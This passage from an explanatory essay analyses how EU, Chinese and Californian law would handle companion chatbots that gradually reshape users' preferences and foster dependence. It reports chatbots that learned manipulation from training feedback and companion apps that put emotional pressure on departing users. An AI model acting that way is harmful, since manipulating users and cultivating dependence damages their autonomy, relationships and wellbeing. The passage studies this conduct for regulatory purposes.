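The third condition requires a baseline, as the formal models do. An effect alone can meet the second, even if the company didn't set out to distort anyone's behaviour. The word "purposefully" in the first condition seems to require intent, but in its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission says that a system can use manipulative techniques even if no person intended it to, for example because it learned them from feedback during training. Williams and Carroll's simulated chatbots learned manipulation this way.

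A gradual shift in preferences would rarely meet all four conditions. Suppose a chatbot makes a man slightly less interested in his friends each month. He may never make a decision that anyone could identify, and seeing friends once a fortnight instead of once a week is probably not significant harm. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, refer to harms that accumulate over time, so a case could succeed if he ended up isolated and ill, but by then the baseline would be very hard to reconstruct.

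Experiments could help show effects on groups, which the article explicitly mentions. In a hypothetical experiment, a company randomly gives 10,000 users a warm chatbot and another 10,000 a plain one. Over the next year, 600 people in the warm group leave their partners, compared with 500 in the plain group. If chance can't explain the gap, the warm version led to about 100 extra separations, but nobody can tell which of the 600 these were. If the warm version kept no couples together, each of the 600 has about a one-in-six chance of being a person whose decision it changed. A regulator could therefore show an effect on the group even though no individual could show that the chatbot changed her decision. The regulator would still have to show a manipulative technique and significant harm, and some of the extra separations may have been good for the people involved.

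Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. Loneliness isn't named, and it is unclear whether it would count as a social situation.

### China's rules on human-like services

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on July 15, 2026. They apply to AI that imitates a human personality and interacts with people emotionally. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 addressed dependence more directly than the European Act does. It prohibited providers from designing services to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction, and from using emotional traps to lead people into unreasonable decisions. The wording in force may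 differ.

Under a ban on design goals, a regulator could use internal documents, training rewards and product targets to show that a company wanted users to become dependent, even if no user could prove harm. The draft would therefore have covered a company that deliberately and gradually steered users towards the AI itself. It would have been less useful against a company that rewarded its AI only for high ratings and made users dependent as a side effect, unless regulators were willing to infer the goal from the result.

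The draft also contained duties that don't depend on anyone's goals. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. The requirement to let users leave easily addresses companion apps that put emotional pressure on people who say goodbye. A regulator could check compliance as De Freitas and colleagues did, by sending farewells and reading the replies.

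The draft would be harder to apply to preferences about other matters, because someone would have to decide that a user's choice was unreasonable and that an emotional trap had caused it. Dana's decision to leave Tom might be reasonable even if the conversation that led to it was one-sided. The standard also gives officials considerable power to decide which preferences are acceptable, which is a risk in a law meant to protect people's choices.

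### California's companion chatbot law

California's law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and they must have a published protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. By default, they must also remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

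These duties are much easier to check than the European conditions, because an inspector can see whether a notice appeared. A person injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. But a shift in preferences isn't itself a violation. If an operator gives every required notice and follows its protocol, an adult who gradually stops confiding in her husband has no claim under this law, even if she can prove the chatbot caused it.

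An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that provision before the bill passed. The provision concerned the chatbot's design, so enforcing it would not have required proof that any user's wishes had changed.

Telling users that they are talking to an AI may somewhat reduce how understood they feel, as the AI label did in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. But participants in the trials by Shi, Kirk and their colleagues knew they were talking to an AI, and many still came to want more of its company.
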